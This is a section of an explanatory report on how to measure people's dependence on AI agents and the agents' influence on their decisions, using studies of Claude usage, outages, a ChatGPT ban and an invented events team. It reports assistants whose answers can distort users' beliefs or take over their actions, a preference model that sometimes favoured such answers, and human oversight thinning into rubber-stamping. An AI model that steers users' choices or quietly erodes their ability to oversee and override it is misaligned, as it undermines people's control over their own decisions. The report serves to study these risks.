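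Wilmers and colleagues describe private work (unlogged meetings and direct messages) as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the guides because it concerns conversations colleagues would have had anyway. Anthropic has a norm that people can state and, presumably, argue about, whereas the events team drifted into writing shorter emails.

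Agents may not be the only reason for the norm, because a company that hires quickly also has many newcomers who need to find out what was decided. Researchers could separate the two causes by checking whether the norm is stronger in teams that use agents more, after allowing for how many of their members are new.

The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth. Hochstein adds that the researchers think engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation. In the events team, the agent made the meeting shorter and narrowed what it covered. At Anthropic, agents may have left people with more to discuss, although time spent in meetings doesn't measure whether vague worries get discussed.

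### What changed after the 2025 staff study

In August 2025, when agents were less capable, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined records of their use of Claude Code. Employees reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it.

One obstacle was what an engineer called the cold start problem. He knew a great deal about his team's code that Claude didn't know at the start of a session, and he preferred doing the task himself to spending time writing it all into a prompt. A year later, the company had thousands of guides for agents. These may have solved his problem by recording what people like him knew, although neither study followed the same team through the change.

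A written guide saves little time if each person needs it only once, but much more if many agents consult it every day. If a guide takes two hours to write and saves five minutes per session, it has saved as much time as it took to write after 24 sessions. That might take half a year for one occasional user or a morning for a large group of agents. Use by agents could therefore justify writing documentation that nobody would have written for colleagues alone.

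In the 2025 interviews, employees also described first asking Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. One senior employee regretted that junior staff came to him less often. If newcomers learned how the team weighs its decisions from those conversations, they might not learn it from Claude's answers to their immediate questions. But some employees found they learned faster and could attempt work outside their speciality.

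Both studies found that employees produced more, and the later one has better evidence. In 2025, employees estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Anthropic cites a finding by the research non-profit METR that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them on code they knew well. In 2026, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but a person may adopt a tool at the start of a project that would have been productive anyway.

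Neither comparison shows how employees would manage if they lost the agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code and that nobody has a complete mental model of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Large programs written by people also tend to be too big for one person to remember, so the important question is whether somebody understands each part. Some engineers in the 2025 study already worried that they were losing the skills to write and criticise code. The trial of programmers learning a new library gives that worry some support for newcomers, but not for experts.

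### How much freedom people give their agents

Claude Code's usage records show that people are letting it do more before they step in. In the 2025 staff study, it typically took about 20 actions between human inputs, up from about 10 six months earlier. Designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10% of its use, and building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

One engineer compared how his use of Claude Code had changed to his use of Google Maps. At first he used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of routes he mostly knew, and eventually for his daily commute. If it suggests a different route to work, he takes it and trusts that it has considered the options.

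His account suggests that people trust an agent more as they gain experience. The staff data don't confirm this, because they compare two dates rather than beginners with experienced users, and the models improved between those dates. A person who started with the later model might have let it take 20 actions on her first day. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to compare new and long-standing users doing similar tasks with the same model in the same month.

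Anthropic also analysed a larger dataset of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of only about 1.7 sessions per person. Researchers could use a sample like this to compare people with different amounts of experience, if the records include when each person started, but they couldn't follow most people as they gain experience.

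Even if experience clearly led people to interrupt agents less, a count of uninterrupted actions couldn't show why. People may learn which tasks an agent does reliably and stop interrupting those, which is good supervision. They may also get tired of approving each step. The engineers in the 2025 study mostly described the first reason. They delegated work that they could easily check or that mattered little, and kept decisions that needed knowledge of the organisation.

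People can also give an agent more freedom without depending on it. The engineer with the map can probably still drive to work when his phone is dead, because he knew the route before he used the map, but someone who moved to the city last year and has always followed the map may not be able to. Two people could therefore let an agent take the same number of uninterrupted actions and fare very differently without it.

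### Potential disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* studies influence directly, but in consumer chats rather than offices. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying patterns in conversations. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

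Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about whether the area is a forest at all. It could pressure her to rank economic needs above the trees when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks, but be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, and the draft could misstate her position. This last case resembles the experiment in which people who had decided to withdraw an investment sent a letter suspending it.

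Transcripts seldom show what users believed beforehand or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, using grades such as moderate and severe. Under action distortion, they describe users who asked for ready-made romantic messages, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges in one conversation. The assistant wrote the messages, chose the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before sending. Users appeared to send the messages with little change and came back for the next one.

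Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Office work may therefore carry less of this risk, although a technical conversation can still involve an important decision, such as which supplier to drop.

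The researchers also rated "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but may make it more likely. These include whether a user is vulnerable, relies on the assistant, or treats it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. In general, the stronger these factors were, the more often the researchers found potential or actual disempowerment.

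A rating of reliance does not measure dependence. A user who asks an assistant to write every message in a courtship is relying on it, but she may have written good messages before and may still be able to. Another user may ask for help only once a month, but with a task he can no longer do himself. Their transcripts would not show how well they managed before or would manage now without help.

The definition deliberately leaves out most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They would count this as disempowering only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. By this standard, an events team that could no longer organise a conference without its tracker might not be disempowered. The low rates therefore offer some reassurance about influence within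 single chats, but almost none about dependence.

### Users liked the conversations that raised concern

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. Users who give feedback may differ from those who don't, so the result may not hold for all users.

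Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may like such answers at the time and regret them later, or may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Some users expressed regret after sending a message the assistant had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Others may have been content, and researchers can't use a thumbs-up given at the end of a chat to distinguish the two groups.

The finding makes the earlier concern about training more plausible. Developers often train an assistant using scores from a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

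The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to them. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have started to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Where the records stop

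In each of these studies, Anthropic examined its own customers, staff or conversations. Its interviews covered companies that use Claude, so they probably missed companies that had tried agents and abandoned them. Interviewees may also have preferred to describe projects that went well. The 2025 staff study acknowledges that Anthropic's engineers have early access to advanced tools and work in a stable field, which makes them a poor guide to the average office.

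The studies still contain much that doesn't flatter the company. Interviewees complained about checking, and few uses directly benefited workers. Sharma and colleagues reported that users approved of conversations that might harm them. A vendor has little reason to invent such findings, so they deserve more confidence than an employee's estimate that Claude made him 50% more productive.

Even honest conversation records leave out what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic has acknowledged that its analysis tool could show what happened within conversations with Claude but not what came afterwards. In the events team, a complete log would show the agent building the spreadsheet and reading ever shorter emails, but not the notebook going into a drawer or the coordinator deciding not to mention the volunteer's complaint.

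Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries. A lawyer in Israel said he saved time by reviewing contracts with AI, but feared he was losing his ability to read on his own. His fear is worth testing, but people can't easily judge whether a skill has faded while they still have AI's help. People who agree to talk to an AI interviewer may also be unusually interested in AI.

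Outside researchers have some ways to rely less on the vendor. METR ran its own study, so its finding about overestimated productivity is a useful check on the staff survey. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot Anthropic has begun, in which outsiders set the questions and a privacy-preserving system analyses the conversations within the company. The article also notes that researchers can use public collections of conversations more freely, but that these may contain too much entertainment and experimentation to represent professional work.

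The pilot gives outsiders more say over the questions, but the data still come from one vendor's conversations. An independent survey could instead start from a list of employers using any agent, including those that have since stopped. It could ask staff whether they had changed how they write messages, what they no longer write down, and whether anyone had told them to make these changes. Separately asking managers the same questions about their staff would show whether people notice these changes in their own work or only in other people's.

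## How to measure dependence and influence

A survey can record whether people think their work has changed, but a team usually has to change how people work with an agent to find out whether they depend on it or decide differently because of it. Six measures cover the four links, and a team can take most of them with its own records and a few weeks of work.

| Measure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
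|---|---|---|
| Who created or changed the artifact | Whether the agent, its user or its maker started the change | The person who asked for a list may not have chosen its form |
| Human time spent feeding the artifact | How far people have adapted | Habits that save time don't show up |
| A new colleague works from it without the agent | Whether people can still use it | Nobody can spot what the record leaves out |
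| Removal test | Dependence | Lost help can look like lost ability |
| Swap test | How much of the benefit needs one particular agent | The second agent may simply be worse |
| Randomised format | Influence on decisions | Some changed decisions matter to nobody |

### Who shaped the artifact, and who feeds it

Version histories show who saved a change, with the gaps already described. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits that named Claude as a co-author, but had to discard 1.6 million that lacked an author's login. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 28,154 commits from Claude's own account by November 2025, but Claude's work also appears elsewhere.

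Session logs can also record what prompted the agent's work. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions by GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, 99.9% of sessions have a recorded trigger. People started most of them, for example by mentioning the agent in a comment (29.5%) or assigning it an issue (18.0%). Alerts and failed automated workflows started about 2%. Another 10.8% came through chat, other programs or connected services, and could have been started by people or machines.

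Because the trigger alone doesn't show who shaped the result, a fuller record would separately note who asked for the artifact, who chose its form and who approved it. For the events team's tracker, it would show that a team member asked for it, the agent chose its form and nobody approved it.

The team could keep a diary for two weeks to measure how much time people spend feeding the tracker. If each of the five members spends 12 minutes a day rewording emails and correcting statuses, that comes to five hours a week, while the shorter Monday meeting saves the team just under three. The tracker may still be worthwhile if it saves time elsewhere, and the team should subtract from the five hours the time it used to spend on the notebook.

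The diary has to include everyone the agent affects. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after GitHub Copilot's launch, core contributors to open-source projects wrote less code and reviewed more of other people's. A study that timed only the people using Copilot could have missed the extra reviewing.

Time is also a poor measure of habits that make work quicker. A terse email takes less time to write than a rambling one, so the team's hours could fall as its members adapt further. Counting how many emails express a doubt, in samples from before and after the tracker was introduced, would detect changes that the diary doesn't record.

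### Whether a new colleague could take over

For this test, someone who has never used the agent gets the sheet, the templates and a week's work. She has to complete ten bookings, explain the status of each, and identify the ones most likely to go wrong. If she can't tell what "Waiting" means or whom the team is waiting for, the record works better for the agent than for people.

Newcomers struggle with most jobs, so her result should be compared with that of another newcomer who does similar bookings from the old notebook. Neither newcomer should get help from colleagues, or the test would measure the colleagues' memory.

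Even a perfect score would show only that people can use what is on the sheet. The newcomer could not know about the volunteer's complaint, because it isn't there. Somebody should therefore compare the sheet with a sample of the original emails and phone notes, and count the matters missing from it.

### The removal test

A removal test takes the agent away for a time and compares the work with its level before adoption. Suppose the events team also makes bookings for the association's smaller events, with these invented results:

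| Period | Bookings a week | Compared with the level before the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 40 | |
| With the agent | 60 | +50% |
| Just after removal | 28 | −30% |
| Three weeks later | 38 | −5% |

The immediate shortfall is (40 − 28) ÷ 40, or 30%, and the lasting one is (40 − 38) ÷ 40, or 5%. A manager who compared 28 with 60 would overstate the dependence by reporting a fall of 53%. Of the 32 lost bookings, 20 were gains from the agent's help, and only the other 12 indicate dependence.

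The immediate figure is most useful for planning for outages, and the lasting figure for deciding whether the team could give up the agent. If the team recovers steadily, it makes about 21 fewer bookings over the three weeks than it would have at its old level. The agent adds roughly that many in a week, so the team could reasonably accept this much dependence.

Much of the early shortfall might come from disrupted routines, such as restarting the notebook. The remaining shortfall of two bookings could reflect faded skills, facts that nobody wrote down, or chance. If weekly bookings have a standard deviation of five, the team would need roughly 100 weeks of data on each side to distinguish 38 from 40 reliably. Researchers can detect a large lasting loss in a single office, but they would have to combine data from many offices to detect a small one.

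The old level can also go out of date. If two experienced members have left since January, the team might now manage only 35 bookings even if it had never used an agent. Checking similar teams that never adopted one would show whether 40 is still a fair comparison.

The team should decide before the test whether to keep the sheet when it removes the agent. Removing only the agent measures how much the team needs the agent, while removing the sheet as well measures how much it needs the whole arrangement, which it could lose if a vendor closed its account. The team should count missed deadlines and complaints as well as bookings, since it could keep up the number of bookings by handling each one less carefully.

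An ordinary week may also be too easy a test. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the harm appears under stress, such as an outage, an audit or a problem the AI handles badly. Output falls further when the event is more severe and when the person has handed more checking and error-correction to the AI. The model is theoretical, but it suggests including a disruption in the test, such as a venue that cancels at short notice.

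### Ten people without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users of language models in South Korea to avoid them for four working days and keep a diary. The analysis covered ten people, six of them students.

Participants postponed or dropped tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long things would take. They disliked asking other people for help, though some found it more useful than the AI. They also understood their work more clearly and felt it was more their own, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

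All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. One junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues still interpret the gaps as signs that people had reorganised their work around the technology, and advise against reading them as lost skill. Their study can't show which interpretation is right, because they didn't measure how participants worked before they had language models.

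The study also shows how volunteers can distort a removal test. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People who can choose when to give up an agent will tend to choose a quiet week. Several participants also saved tasks until after the study, so a short test may mainly measure how long people can postpone their work.

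The researchers selected participants partly by a questionnaire about dependence, scored from 6 to 36. A content creator who used language models more than 20 times a day scored 16, while an English teacher who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Frequent use is evidently different from a feeling of dependence. Neither measures how well a person would manage without a language model, and the ratings of reliance in *Who's in Charge?* don't either.

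### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Government bans and technical failures sometimes cut off access to AI for people who did not volunteer to go without it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Researchers could then compare Italian programmers' public work on GitHub with that of programmers in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italians' releases of finished software fell by about 50% for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that result with a comparison of more than 36,000 users' output in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output showed no systematic change, although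 they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two days of the ban.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users over four months and reached a different conclusion. They estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, and that novices benefited most from having it. They argue that a few days is too short a window because software takes repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. The two studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries, so the length of the window may not be the only reason their results differ.

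Neither result shows dependence, because both studies compared the ban with the weeks just before it, when ChatGPT was available. In the events team's terms, they compared 28 with 60 and left out the 40. A fall of 6.4% could be due entirely to losing ChatGPT's help. Measuring dependence would require a comparison with the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Even then, nobody could have used it for much more than four months before the ban, which left little time for skills to fade.

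People could also get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and GitHub Copilot and other assistants remained available. The studies averaged over every programmer in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT was then a chatbot, with no trackers or instruction files for people to arrange their work around.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of AI outages between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some programmers write software that trades automatically on Ethereum, for example by exploiting price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and the trades it makes, so Wu could study the two separately.

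On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 66% two days later and 123% three days later, though that rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The same people released other kinds of program at close to the usual rate, so a general slowdown is a less likely explanation.

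Programs already in use kept trading. An office may see the same split during an outage, because finished templates still work while new ones have to wait. The events team's sheet would stay readable, but nobody would be updating it.

These results are good evidence that many of the programmers used AI to write new code, but weaker evidence that they depended on it. If a service will probably return by evening, waiting is often sensible even for someone who could do the job by hand. Wu also has no measure of how often the same people released programs before they had AI. Researchers learn more about ability from outages that last longer than people are willing to wait.

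Removing the agent can even show that people have learned something. Wu cites *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster when it went down. If the events team handled 45 bookings a week after losing its agent, it would have kept some of the benefit without being dependent.

### The swap test

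A swap test gives the same artifacts to a different agent. Suppose the first agent raised the events team's output from 40 to 60 bookings a week, and a second agent, using the same sheet, templates and notes, raises it to 57. The team loses 3 of the 20 added bookings, so 15% of the gain was tied to the first agent.

That 15% could have two causes. The files may suit the first agent better, or the second may just be less capable. To tell these apart, the team would also have to try both agents without the accumulated files:

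| Condition | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the team's files | 60 | 57 |
| Without them, if the second agent is less capable | 50 | 47 |
| Without them, if the files suit the first agent better | 50 | 50 |

If the two agents made 50 and 47 bookings without the files, the files would help both equally, and the team could switch agents without losing any of that benefit. If both made 50, the files would add ten bookings for the first agent and only seven for the second. The second agent should also have time to adjust before the comparison, since its first week may include mistakes that a few corrections would prevent.

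A real swap took place in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in Claude Code. During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with a lower score on a standard coding test.

Hua compared these programmers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. When the first group had access to Fable 5, projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of its pull requests within a week. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points fewer to 4.3 points more, so chance could explain the difference. After the suspension ended, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, so these programmers did not return to it for most of their work.

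This suggests that programmers can change models with little loss, but the test was easy. The programmers in it had used Fable 5 for only three days and had hardly had time to build anything around it. They also stayed with the same vendor and could keep using the same software, so their instruction files would still load.

The measure also had little room to change, because projects already accepted more than 90% of these pull requests. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers who had proposed the pull requests accepted 95% of them themselves. A team that moved a year of stored memory to another company's agent might have far more trouble.

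A good result on a swap test says nothing about working without any agent, so the team would still need the removal test.

### Randomising a format

To measure influence, a team can randomize a detail of a format and count how often decisions change. The detail should be one that nobody asked for and that ought not to matter.

Suppose the agent lists quotes from two caterers for each booking, one of which the team used last time. For 400 bookings, or just under seven weeks' work, a random draw decides which caterer comes first. These results are also invented:

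| Order | Bookings | Times the team chose its previous caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous caterer listed first | 200 | 124 (62%) |
| Previous caterer listed second | 200 | 96 (48%) |

The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24. If the estimate is right, the order determines at least 14 of every 100 choices. The number could be higher, because a few people may avoid whatever comes first, and their choices would partly offset those of the people who favor it.

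Any list has an order, even one in a notebook, so the result doesn't show that the agent made the team's choices worse. The two caterers may also be equally good. To find out whether the influence matters, the team could review some of the bookings, with the quotes side by side and plenty of time, and count the choices it would reverse.

Testing a default priority is harder because marking one item High may leave the team without time for another. Comparing the two items would then exaggerate the effect, since the first gained time that the second lost. A better test keeps the same default for a whole week and chooses each week's default at random. Each week then counts as a single case, so the test takes months.

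The same design can test the effect of messages the agent leaves out of the tracker. In randomly chosen weeks, the agent could add a plain list of those messages, and the team would compare how often it changed a plan in weeks with and without the list. If the volunteer's message had been listed, the team might have chosen somewhere other than the bar. Someone should record these decisions outside the tracker, or the test will have the same gaps as the tracker.

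Everyone involved should know that formats will vary, even if they don't know which version they have. The team should exclude details that could hurt someone if missed, such as food allergies or wheelchair access needs. People who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, so the test may understate the effect in everyday work.

### Measures for companies and societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring loss of human influence across society. Their suggested measures include AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

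These figures could reveal large shifts that no single office would notice. Unsupervised spending looks the most practical to measure, because companies already keep payment records. But most of the proposals measure how much AI does, and people may be glad to have it do more. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from harmful displacement as an unsolved research question.

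The proposals could also miss the kind of influence the events team experienced, since a board may vote on every item it sees even when an agent has chosen those items. Legislation can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) suggests measuring the share of actions that AI starts and how often people override them. It predicts that people will step in less as organisations hand more work to AI, and warns that a person who only approves decisions under time pressure has little real control.

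An override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the agent made. Suppose the events team changes 3 of the agent's 100 proposed statuses. If the agent made 3 mistakes, the team caught them all, but if it made 30, the team missed 27.

Planting known mistakes can help estimate how many real ones people miss. With the team's agreement, someone could plant 20 false statuses in a copy of the sheet and count how many the members notice. If they notice eight, they catch about 40% of errors, and their three real overrides imply that the agent made seven or eight mistakes. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to spot. People may also look harder when they know that some errors are planted, and they can't override an item that the agent never proposed.

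### Testing a fallback

A fallback is another way of doing the work when the agent is unavailable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses fallbacks in connection with far larger dangers, but its point applies to an office too. An organisation can keep the legal right and technical means to switch a system off, yet hesitate to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for changing over.

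Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify what would count as a test. The events team could work from the notebook for one week every six months and set a standard beforehand, such as finding every urgent booking within a day and missing no deadlines. This test is easier to pass than a removal test because the team has to maintain only its essential work, not its old level of output. A team that passes every time could therefore still depend on the agent for its other work.

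Announced drills can make a team look less dependent on the agent than it is, because its members may update the notebook the night before or leave the work to the one person who remembers how to do it. The fallback may also share the agent's weaknesses. For example, a second agent running on the same company's model could fail at the same time.

### Telling help from entrenchment

No single result separates ordinary help from entrenchment, because people can depend on an agent and be glad of it. A blind employee who has replaced her old equipment with an agent might do badly on a removal test and still be delighted with the change. The criteria for interpreting these measurements therefore need to take account of what people want.

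| Criterion | The events team | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did users choose the change knowingly? | Only in part. They asked for a list, and the rest developed unnoticed | A choice can be informed at first and costly to undo later |
| Can they reverse it at a bearable cost? | Yes, with a few difficult weeks and perhaps a small lasting loss | The cost may rise as experienced members leave |
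| Can people still read the artifact? | Yes, but they can't see what it leaves out | People may be able to read it and never do so |
| Do decisions move in ways users would reject? | Perhaps, in the case of the bar | Users' standards may have changed, and other people may bear the harm |

People can choose knowingly only if they understand what the new format leaves out. The team could have met this criterion in January with a ten-minute conversation about the columns. But people who understand what they are choosing may still find it hard to leave later. The sponsorship manager who became locked in to a worse product may have fully understood it when she chose it.

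The removal and swap tests supply most of the evidence about reversal. How large a shortfall is bearable depends on the work. A 30% shortfall for a few weeks might be a nuisance for a trade association but unacceptable for an ambulance service. Shu and Wei describe how reversal can become harder as staff numbers fall, procedures for unusual cases lapse, and other tools come to depend on the AI's output. An organization that passes a test once may therefore fail it later.

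The newcomer's test shows whether people can read the artifact. Brief comments that record why each column exists would also help people decide what they could remove. Similar comments kept instruction lists short in Chakrabarti's experiment.

The most important criterion for influence is whether users would reject the changed decisions. It is also the hardest to apply, because using the agent may have changed their standards. Before adopting an agent, a team could list the kinds of issues it wants to hear about, and later compare the list with what reached its meetings. The team should discuss any mismatch rather than treat it as proof of unwanted influence, because members may have had good reasons to change their minds.

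Users' approval also leaves out the views of everyone else. The team might be happy never to hear from the volunteer, even if the volunteer would object. Evaluators should therefore ask the same questions of people who message the agent but did not choose it.

Criteria like these can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe this "tick-box" problem with ethics checklists in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* and try to prevent it by having groups argue over real cases. The events team could do the same with the bar.

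By these criteria, the tracker is mostly ordinary help. The team can read it and could probably give it up without lasting trouble. Its one serious fault is that the team never knowingly agreed to stop hearing about problems that had no date. The team could keep the agent, add a place on the sheet for these problems, and spend the first five minutes of each Monday meeting on them.
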